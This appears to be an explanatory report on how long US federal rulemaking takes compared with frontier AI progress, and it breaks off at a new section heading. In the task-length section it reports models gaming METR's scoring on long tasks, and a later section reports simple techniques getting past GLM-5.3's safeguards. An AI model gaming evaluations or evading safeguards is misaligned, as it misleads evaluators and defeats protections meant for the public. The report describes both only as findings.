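# How fast US agencies can write rules compared with the pace of frontier AI

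## How a US federal rule is made and how its duration is counted

Federal rulemaking is the process by which US agencies write binding regulations. Congress passes a statute that sets a goal and gives an agency power to pursue it, and the agency works out the details in rules. A valid rule binds people and courts just as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote in 1987 that an agency adopting such rules "stands in the place of Congress and makes law." Congress delegates this power mainly because agencies have technical staff that Congress lacks. It can still amend the statute, repeal the rule or cut off the money for enforcing it.

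The speed of this process matters to AI policy because many proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable current models) would have an agency set an AI risk threshold and keep it up to date. An AI risk threshold is a level of training compute, capability, revenue or some other measure above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The best-known American example was in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The number was provisional, because the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Each president needed only to sign an order, but an agency that had written the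 same number into a rule would have had to do much more to change it.

### The steps in section 553

The default procedure for making a rule is in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The section, reproduced in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), is about a page long. Agencies follow this procedure unless the statute that empowers them sets a different one. A few statutes require a trial-like hearing, which can be slow. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* reports that the Food and Drug Administration's hearings on peanut butter took almost four months and produced 7,736 pages of transcript. Courts narrowly interpret the statutory language that requires such hearings, so nearly all rules go through the lighter procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking.

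An agency first publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must state the agency's legal authority and either the terms of the proposal or the subjects and issues involved. Since July 2023, it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. The agency then takes written comments from anyone interested, considers them, and publishes a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days after it is published.

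Modern rulemaking departs furthest from the Act's text in how agencies must answer comments. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), written just after the Act passed, advised agencies that the concise statement needed no elaborate analysis. Courts have since required much more. As Layne (2025) recounts in *How Long Is Long Enough?*, an agency must now respond to every significant comment and disclose the technical studies it relied on. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that changes the rule too much may have to propose it again. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop adding procedures that section 553 does not contain, but these duties survived as interpretations of that section. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, disputed one of them in 2008,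 writing that the duty to disclose studies "cannot be squared with the text."

Section 553 sets no time limit on this work or on the rulemaking as a whole. The closest thing to a deadline is a court's power to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed." Judges use this power sparingly because they know little about an agency's other priorities. In the leading case, from 1984, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had promised Congress a staff recommendation on telephone overcharges by the fall of 1981, and then by the summer of 1984. It missed both dates and committed to a third only once it was in court.

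The same steps apply when an agency amends or repeals a rule. EELP (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law program, cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* on this point. This may be the most important feature of the procedure for an AI risk threshold, because even moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations requires a new proposal, new comments and new answers. However, the 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that "relieves a restriction," so an agency that raised the threshold, freeing some developers from their duties, could put the change into effect on publication. Lowering the threshold to cover more models would not qualify for this exception.

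Some rules are exempt from notice and comment, including rules on military or foreign affairs functions and rules for which the agency finds good cause to skip it. Other laws add work. The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes agencies consider the burden on small businesses, the Paperwork Reduction Act limits the forms they can impose, and many environmental statutes require additional studies. Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before publication.

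### How long the public gets to comment

The APA requires "an opportunity to participate" but doesn't set a number of days for it. The 1947 manual presumed only that agencies would give reasonable notice. The 30 days in the statute are the wait before a rule takes effect, though people often cite them as a minimum comment period. Even the Supreme Court conflated the two in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), when it referred in passing to an APA minimum comment period of 30 days. In SCOTUSblog's *Notice and comment under the Medicare Act*, Anne Joseph O'Connell and Abbe Gluck pointed out that the APA's text contains no such minimum, and left open whether the remark was a mistake or a signal.

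In practice, the minimum period for public comment is 30 days. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to rules, held in 2019 that 30 days is generally the shortest period in which people can review a proposal and comment usefully. Executive orders by Presidents Clinton and Obama set 60 days as the norm, though no one can enforce that in court. Agencies sometimes allow 180 days or more for complex rules.

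The cases that Layne collects show that whether a court accepts a short comment period depends on the circumstances. One appeals court struck down a ten-day period at the Department of Labor. Another rejected 28 days at the FCC, whose usual practice was 90, partly because officials were already circulating a draft of the final rule before the comment period closed. In 2024 a third court accepted 30 days for a securities rule, although the period ran over Thanksgiving and Christmas. The agency was repealing a rule from two years earlier, and the trial judge thought the arguments "had already been assembled." That reasoning would help an agency that revisits an AI risk threshold soon after setting it. It would help much less with a first threshold, because the subject is technical and nobody has yet made the arguments. An agency setting a first threshold would take a real legal risk if it allowed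 fewer than 60 days for comment.

### The wait before a major rule takes effect

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires a longer wait for major rules. A rule is major if the head of OIRA finds it likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, to raise costs or prices sharply, or to significantly harm competition, innovation, or the like. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted only 1,177 major rules among the more than 27,000 rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). It is hard to say in advance whether a rule setting an AI risk threshold would be major. It might bind only a handful of companies, but they spend so much on training models that its effect could easily reach $100 million a year.

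Under the Congressional Review Act, a major rule cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. The statute, in govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees*, lets the President lift the wait by executive order for an emergency or for national security, and an agency can avoid it by finding good cause. The wait is meant to let Congress disapprove a rule before companies spend money complying. By April 2026 Congress had used the Act to overturn 42 rules.

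Agencies often set effective dates for major rules too early. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (April 2026) examined all 462 major rules of the Biden administration and found that 119, about a quarter, had effective dates that were too early, with no exception claimed. Of these, 19 were less than five days early and 43 were more than 30 days early. Part of the cause is paper delivery. Both chambers require paper copies, the House also requires an ink signature, and a rule can take weeks to move from a Capitol drop-off point to the right office, so an agency has to print an effective date before it knows when the 60 days will begin. The Department of Health and Human Services, which issued 53 of the 119 rules, also sometimes counted from the day a rule went on public display, which always comes before publication.

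None of this gives agencies a dependable way to save time, because the statutory wait generally overrides an earlier date printed in the rule. Allowing more time is safer. All eight Department of Energy rules that set the effective date 75 days after publication met the requirement, while seven of the nine that set it at 60 or 62 days did not.

### The shortest lawful calendar

These requirements set a minimum duration for an ordinary major rule, meaning one to which no exception or special statute applies. The APA's 30-day wait runs during the Congressional Review Act's 60 days, so it adds no time to the total.

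| Step | Bare minimum | With the usual margins |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Answering comments and writing the final rule | no set minimum | no set minimum |
| Wait from publication to effect | 60 days | 75 days |
| Total | 90 days plus writing time | 135 days plus writing time |

With only the minimum waiting periods, an agency that published a proposal on March 2, 2026 could have closed comments on April 1, published the final rule the next day and had it take effect on June 1. No agency could safely do this. Publishing the final rule that quickly would be good evidence that officials had made up their minds before reading the comments, which is why the FCC's 28-day rule failed. These dates also leave out all the work before the proposal, including the economic analysis and the first White House review, as well as the second White House review before the final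 rule. By the same count, a rule that is not major would take 60 days plus writing time.

The fixed waits therefore take months. When a rule takes years, the rest of the time is spent preparing the proposal, answering the comments and getting drafts through review. The APA sets no time limit on any of these steps.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A statement that a rule "took three years" means little without a stated start and end point. Open Casebook notes that agencies may spend years on studies and consultation before they propose a rule, and that lawsuits often follow publication.

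The count can start with the statute that orders or permits the rule, or with the rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the government issues twice a year, usually in April and October (Hobnob Blog, *Federal Register / Rulemaking / Unified Agenda*, 2012). It can also start with the proposed rule, which is the easiest starting point to find because it has an exact date in the Federal Register. The count can end when the agency publishes the final rule, when the rule takes effect, when companies must comply (often later, since many rules allow time to prepare) or when the last lawsuit ends.

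Take an invented rule. Congress orders an agency to set an AI risk threshold in January of year 1. The plan first appears in the Unified Agenda that October. The agency publishes its proposal in January of year 3 and the final rule in July of year 4. The rule takes effect in September of year 4, developers must comply a year after that, and a court rejects the last challenge in January of year 7. This single history yields twelve durations, in months:

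| Clock starts at | Publication | Effect | Compliance | End of litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 42 | 44 | 56 | 72 |
| First agenda listing | 33 | 35 | 47 | 63 |
| Proposal | 18 | 20 | 32 | 48 |

The agency could say the rule took a year and a half and a critic could say six years, and both would be accurate. The last column needs careful reading because a lawsuit does not suspend a rule unless the agency or a court postpones it. Developers in this example might have been complying for sixteen months before the final ruling.

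The right way to measure a rule's duration depends on the question. For a first threshold, the time from statute to compliance shows how long the public waits for the protection that Congress ordered. An update to an existing threshold needs no new statute, so it is fairer to start counting when the agency recognizes that the number is out of date. That moment usually leaves no public record, but the agenda listing is a rough substitute. A comparison with legislatures should use equivalent start and end points. Comparing an agency's 18 months from proposal to publication with the full life of a bill, from first draft to the day companies must comply, would make the agency look too fast. All twelve figures describe rules that the agency finished. A rulemaking that officials abandon after four years has no publication date, so any average of the time to publication excludes it.

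## The argument that agencies adapt faster than legislatures

The case for putting an agency in charge of AI risk thresholds rests mostly on speed. Its clearest statement is in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024). Passing a law takes more effort than writing a rule and can fail at more points, so agencies can update rules "more quickly and easily than Congress can amend laws." This is the agility claim. As an argument, it has four premises:

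1. AI risk thresholds go out of date quickly.
2. An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can.
3. Faster change gives better thresholds.
4. Courts will let the change stand.

Therefore, legislatures should leave the thresholds to an agency. This conclusion depends on all four premises. If a threshold stayed accurate for ten years, it would hardly matter who could change it fastest. A faster change also saves no time if a court strikes it down.

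| Premise | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Thresholds date quickly | Within a year or two, risky models fall below the line or harmless ones rise above it | The same line still picks out the risky models years later |
| 2. Agencies are faster | Agencies finish amendments sooner than legislatures, counting from equivalent starting points | Legislatures keep pace, or agencies leave rules alone that they know are outdated |
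| 3. Faster is better | Quick updates catch more of the risky models and seldom need correcting | Quick updates often contain mistakes, or adjust a measure that no longer tracks risk |
| 4. Courts allow it | Updated rules stay in force during lawsuits and survive them | Courts suspend or cancel the updates |

Premise 2 is about what agencies *can* do, which may differ from what they do. An agency that can change a number in a year might leave it alone for ten, so a fair test has to count the updates that agencies never started. Frontier AI offers no direct test yet. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the federal government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models.

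The closest precedent is the US restriction on supercomputer exports in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the Institute for Law & AI judges that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. This is good evidence for premise 1. It gives some support to premise 2, since officials did keep raising the threshold, though export rules are generally exempt from notice and comment. But it counts against premise 3, because updating the threshold could not fix a measure that no longer tracked what mattered.

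The AI threshold has changed less so far. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress that would cover any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure. The figure may still be a good one, or drafters may be copying one another.

### From Landis to frontier AI

The classic defense of handing technical work to agencies is *The Administrative Process* (1938) by James Landis, who had helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission. It argued mainly from expertise rather than speed. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar 2015) finds that Landis valued agencies for their expertise and specialization, and wanted them independent enough of politicians for expertise to develop. In the lecture *Administrative Law and the Courts* (1938), Landis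 recalled that legislatures had once set railroad rates themselves, but created agencies because the work was too technically difficult for them.

Two decades later, Landis (1960) reviewed the agencies' record for President-elect Kennedy in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* and found "inordinate delay" in deciding cases at nearly every agency. The Federal Power Commission had 2,313 gas rate cases pending and expected to need 13 years to clear them. With the new cases it expected, it could not catch up until 2043 even if it tripled its staff.

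Those figures concern individual cases, so they are only indirect evidence about rulemaking. Another of his examples is closer to updating a threshold. In 1952 the FCC adopted a plan for allocating television frequencies. The plan had plainly failed by 1955, but by 1960 the FCC had made little progress on fixing it. Landis blamed indecision, and suspected that the commissioners hoped a Senate investigation would solve the problem for them. The Power Commission, too, had apparently let its backlog grow because it expected Congress to take the work away. An AI agency could easily delay for the same reason while Congress debates new AI bills.

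Speed became much more prominent once people began to write about AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards that allow "rapid iteration to keep pace with the technology." One of their options was for an expert regulator to keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology and society's defenses changed. They also warned that governments that act too early could lock in badly aimed burdens, and they wanted regular updates partly for that reason. Their proposal depends heavily on premise 2, because if updates are slow, regulating early could lock in those burdens.

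In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler lists the pace of AI as the first challenge. He thinks existing agencies lack agility because they have kept an industrial-era habit of issuing detailed commands. He wants a new agency that would identify a problem, publish its analysis and set a deadline for a group from industry, civil society and government to draft a code of conduct. The agency could edit the code line by line, approve it and enforce it. An advisory group would monitor the results and restart the cycle when new problems appeared. Wheeler points to similar arrangements in finance and electricity, but doesn't estimate how long one cycle would take. Approving a binding code would probably also require notice and comment, unless Congress said otherwise.

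### Expertise and insulation are separate reasons

An agency can know more than a legislature without moving faster. *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, an essay by John Nay and Troy Paredes in The Regulatory Review, calls for "adaptive, expert-led regulation," and most of its advice is to hire engineers and AI researchers into agencies. Hiring them would probably produce better rules and might help an agency notice sooner that a threshold was out of date, but it would not shorten a comment period.

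The three reasons to delegate also favor different institutions. If the goal is expertise, an agency could recommend a threshold and Congress could vote on it. If the goal is insulation from politics, something like an independent board whose members serve long terms would be suitable. If the goal is agility, the agency needs short procedures and staff who watch the technology closely. Agility can conflict with insulation, because an agency that politicians can't push may feel little pressure to hurry. Proof that rulemaking is slow would therefore refute the agility claim, but expertise and insulation would still be respectable reasons to let an agency set the threshold.

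### The doubters

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the legal obstacles to approval regulation, under which a developer would need the government's permission to release a model. They expected free-speech and due-process challenges to be manageable and considered the constraints on agency rulemaking the largest obstacle. Rulemaking includes two White House reviews, each of which can take up to 90 days. If the agency also wants new information from companies, it needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which they put at up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 days with the last 60-day White House review included. If developers change how they build or test models, the agency could need clearance again.

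They still want an agency to do the job, but they want Congress to exempt it from much of this procedure. A legislature would therefore have to create the agility deliberately. The proposal also makes premise 3 more important, because the exemptions would remove whatever good the procedure does.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to basing regulation on a training-compute threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They conclude that training compute will become a worse guide to risk, however often and expertly a regulator updates the threshold. They would rather regulate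 any company that spends, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. If they are right, a legislature could set the spending threshold itself and seldom need to revisit it.

They concede that their alternative could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) have more faith in training compute. Three months earlier, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they had argued that a model with more training compute still tends to do better than one with less when both use the same computing power to answer a question. They would keep compute as a first filter, add capability tests, and treat updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI law.

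On premise 4, the Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term, even after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' duty to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view and goes too far in claiming that the decision stops Congress from leaving definitions to agencies. The harder problem is that a statute allowing an agency to update a compute threshold might not allow it to switch to another measure when compute stops being useful.

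### What delay buys

Some of the time that rulemaking takes is useful, so premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds. Public comments can reveal mistakes, especially when companies know much more than officials do. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any compute threshold has to settle, such as whether the compute used to generate artificial training data counts, and whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. An agency that skipped public comment might discover these problems only when companies started reporting figures that nobody could compare.

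Delay also gives companies warning of rules that will bind them. Arnold and Bernardo name surprise as one of three barriers to updating, alongside agency overreach and weak capacity, and they recommend predictably scheduled reviews with notice and a chance to respond. A careful record also helps a rule survive in court, because judges ask whether the agency considered the important problems and explained its choice. But a draft gains nothing from sitting unread in a queue for six months.

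Some simple arithmetic shows when haste is worth it. Suppose an outdated threshold does *d* units of harm a month and a quicker procedure saves *m* months. Haste also adds a probability *p* of a serious mistake, which costs *e* units a month for the *c* months it takes to correct. The quick route is better when

*d* × *m* > *p* × *e* × *c*.

If the old threshold does 1 unit of harm a month, replacing it 12 months sooner prevents 12 units. If rushing adds a 25% chance of a mistake that does 3 units of harm a month and takes 20 months to correct, the expected harm is 15 units, so the slower route is better. If the agency could correct the mistake in 8 months, the expected harm would drop to 6 units and the faster route would be better. An agency that can fix its errors quickly can therefore accept a higher risk of making them. An agency that rushes out a rule under a special exemption, but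 has to use the ordinary procedure to repair it, takes on the higher risk of error without being able to correct mistakes quickly.

A hypothetical agency learns that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help people design dangerous viruses. Within six weeks, and without taking comments, it lowers its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. But the model's ability came from specialized biological data, which any of several developers could have explained in comments. The new threshold covers forty harmless models and misses the next dangerous one, which a company trains on the same data with 5 × 10^24 operations. When that model comes out, the agency's few reviewers are busy reading reports on the other forty.

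Suppose a new training method needs only 10^25 operations to match a model that previously took 10^26. The agency immediately recognizes that 10^25 is the right threshold, but needs two years to finish the rule. Meanwhile, a developer trains a dangerous model just above 10^25 operations, skips the safety tests the rule would have required, and publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Thousands of people download them. The final rule is well reasoned and survives in court, but the agency cannot recall the copies. The formula above understates this kind of loss because the harm continues after the agency updates the threshold.

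An agency's time is best spent choosing what to measure, since outsiders are likely to know something about that choice that the agency doesn't. Once people broadly accept the measure, changing the threshold should be quick, particularly when waiting could do permanent harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, roughly followed this division. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the bill's compute threshold, but changing a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, would have required a new statute. The bill may have fixed the wrong number in statute. The Institute for Law & AI observes that computing power has become much cheaper over time, so models trained with far more than 10^26 operations could eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

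## How much frontier AI changes during one rulemaking

The first premise of the agility claim is that AI risk thresholds go out of date quickly. Testing it means estimating how much AI changes between the day an agency picks a threshold and the day the rule takes effect. The most useful measures track general capability, the length of tasks models can finish, and the supply of computing power, though none of them measures risk directly.

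### General capability

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with other scores, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the data. Older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

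The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this feature, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous one. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released through June, reaches 168 when extended to November, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval is about 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

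Extending such lines is risky. Extending the older, slower trend in early 2025 would have predicted a top score of about 146 by November 2026, 28 points too low. The slope also depends on the chosen start date. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which dated the speed-up to April 2024, was about 15 points a year. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work in a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

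### Task length

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person needs for tasks, mostly in software, at which the model succeeds half the time. Frontier models' time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the recent doubling time was about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

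METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough, and in January 2026 it already had relatively few that the latest models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a listed time horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's table includes no newer frontier model, and METR lists some later ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without a time horizon. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited and that it may measure some releases late or skip them. The results for long tasks are also inflated. Reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, which Metavert attributes to models gaming the scoring.

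The pace differs between skills. Lyptus Research applied the same kind of measure to 291 hacking tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. That is somewhat slower than METR's recent figure, but at that rate the horizon still becomes more than four times as long each year.

### Computing power

Most proposed AI risk thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, which developers seldom publish. The supply of AI chips is easier to track. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Supply is only a rough guide to the size of the largest training runs, which could grow faster or slower because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

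### The arithmetic of a slow rule

If a quantity doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months, the quantity grows during the rulemaking by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

The capability index rises by a roughly constant 14 points a year instead of doubling, so its gain over *T* months is 14 × *T*/12 points. The table applies both formulas to rulemakings of 12, 30 and 48 months.

| Measure | Pace | 12 months | 30 months | 48 months |
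|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 14 points a year | +14 points | +35 points | +56 points |
| Task length, trend since 2023 | doubles every 129 days | 7 times | 135 times | 2,600 times |
| Task length, trend since 2019 | doubles every 196 days | 3.6 times | 25 times | 170 times |
| Hacking task length | doubles every 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 38 times | 340 times |
| New computing capacity | doubles every 9 months | 2.5 times | 10 times | 40 times |

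These are extrapolations, and the last column is not very reliable. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 2,600 gives a task that would take one person about 15 years of full-time work, and nobody has a test that long. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. Within METR's confidence interval, 30 months of growth could mean a factor of 55 or 440.

A gain of 35 points on the index is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A gain of 56 points is more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Even if progress slowed to its old rate of 6 points a year, the index would rise 15 points during a 30-month rulemaking, about the gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out a year apart.

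### What happens to a line at 10^26 operations

When President Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, the best model on Epoch's index was GPT-4, with a score of 126. The best score has since risen by 48 points, and bills in Congress still use 10^26.

There is no official count of the models that have crossed this line. The order's reporting requirement could have produced one, but President Trump revoked the order. Outsiders have to estimate training compute from clues such as a model's size and the number of chips its developer owns.

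The growth in chips at least suggests how quickly the count could rise. A quantity that doubles every *d* months takes *d* × log2(*k*) months to grow *k* times larger, so with a doubling time of nine months, tenfold growth takes 30 months. Suppose an agency proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations when several developers are training models with 10^25. If their training runs grow in step with the supply of chips, all of them will reach the threshold as a 30-month rulemaking ends. An agency that planned to regulate three companies might then have to regulate ten.

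Meanwhile, better methods let models far below the 10^26-operation line match older models that cost much more to train. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch's index in March 2025 with a score of 144.6. Thirteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0. As its name indicates, the Alibaba model has 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 3 billion of them to process each token, or word fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model of this size would need more than 5,000 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations. No published training set comes close. Some of the model's skill may come from the output of larger models, whose training compute this estimate leaves out. But the result fits a 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for a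 consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Reasoning further weakens the link between training compute and risk, because a model can become more capable after training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan made this point with OpenAI's o1-mini, and the hacking study reported by The Decoder measured the effect. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens on its tasks instead of two million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time, that gain equals about ten months of progress, but it required no additional training and is immediately available to anyone who can pay for the extra tokens. A training threshold treats the model the same at either token budget.

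### When progress makes a threshold wrong

A threshold can still be right after many models pass it, depending on its purpose. Suppose an agency had set a threshold at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, when no other model had reached it. By mid-August 2026, Epoch had given higher scores to 40 newer models from ten developers. If a model at that level can help someone build a weapon, the rule should cover all 40, and the threshold is still right. But if the agency chose 150 only to cover the most advanced model of the day, the threshold was badly out of date within a year.

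If a threshold covers too many models, developers file reports on models that are no longer unusually dangerous, perhaps because society has learned to defend against them, and the agency's reviewers have less time for the dangerous ones. This mistake is the easiest to fix because the agency only has to raise the threshold, and that change is exempt from the 30-day wait.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, and changing the threshold is a less effective fix for it. If Alibaba trained its small Qwen model on 30 trillion tokens, it used about 5 × 10^23 operations. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would be nearly 200 times lower than 10^26, and it would also catch many harmless models.

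A threshold that measures the wrong thing won't work at any level. A limit on training compute, for example, can't account for how many tokens a user later uses on a task. A general capability score can also miss one dangerous skill jumping ahead of the rest. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on a version of a general capability index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests. An agency that watched only the general index could have underestimated the model.

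The growth rates in the table help to predict only some of these changes. Chip supply grows fairly steadily, so an agency can plan for more models crossing a compute threshold. It can also plan, to a lesser extent, for small models catching up. But an agency in 2023 could not have used growth rates to predict that reasoning models would arrive in September 2024. If it had begun a 30-month rulemaking that summer and chosen training compute as its measure at the start, it would have learned about halfway through that the measure was weakening. Switching to another measure then could have meant starting again with a new proposal.

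### How soon open-weight models catch up

Many proposed rules aim at the few companies that build the most capable models. Such a rule controls a capability only until someone else offers it. That control ends mainly when open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the same capability.

On December 3, 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores sooner with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

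Other estimates are similar, and they don't show the gap steadily closing. Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used METR's task lengths, estimated 4.4 months. The choice of test affects the estimate more. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the general figure of three months may be somewhat too short.

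Open-weight models lag closed models by longer on hacking than on general tests, but still by well under a year. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

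Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch's experiments support their finding about the model's abilities. In Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

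Zhipu published GLM-5.3 about five months, or 150 days, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The fixed waiting periods for a major rule take 135 days with the usual margins, not counting the time needed to write the proposal and answer comments. An agency that began a rule when Anthropic made its announcement would almost certainly not have finished by the time GLM-5.3 came out. A rule aimed at a few American companies also would not have bound Zhipu.

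A rule already in force could still help, because it would apply to each new frontier model. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time," in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. If a rule made developers test for dangerous skills and warn the government before release, software companies could use those months to fix the weaknesses the models found. The agency would have to finish the rule before the dangerous model appeared and choose a threshold that still covered it.

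## How long notice-and-comment rulemaking takes

Published estimates of how long a federal rule takes range from under six months to nearly eight years. The difference matters for AI because models advance so far in a single year. Most of the estimates are sound, and they differ mainly because they measure from different starting points and cover different kinds of rules.

### From proposal to final rule

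The shortest estimates count from the day an agency publishes its proposed rule. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin found a median of 12 months in government-wide records going back to 1983, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* The mean was 18 months because a few rules were very slow, and about a tenth took more than three years. Rules that went through White House review were not much slower, with half taking a year or less and about three quarters taking less than 30 months. Times varied more between agencies, with a median of three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which regulates fishing, and 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

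In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee collected all 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior published from 1950 through 1990 and matched them to final rules. Before 1976, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days. After that, it finished only about 40% within 200 days, but 65% within a year and about 90% within two years.

The newest and lowest figure is a median of 168 days, from FRTracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, an online database that paired 100 proposals with final rules over the two years to early 2026. This is probably too low for ordinary rulemaking. The Transportation Department wrote 46 of the 100 rules, and many of its rules are airworthiness directives, which order repairs or inspections on a particular type of aircraft. In 21 of the pairs, the final rule came less than 30 days after the proposal, once the next day. Some of those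 rules may have used an exception to the usual procedure, and some of the pairs look like mismatches. Without the 21, the median would be between six months and a year, close to the Yackees' result.

### From the start of work

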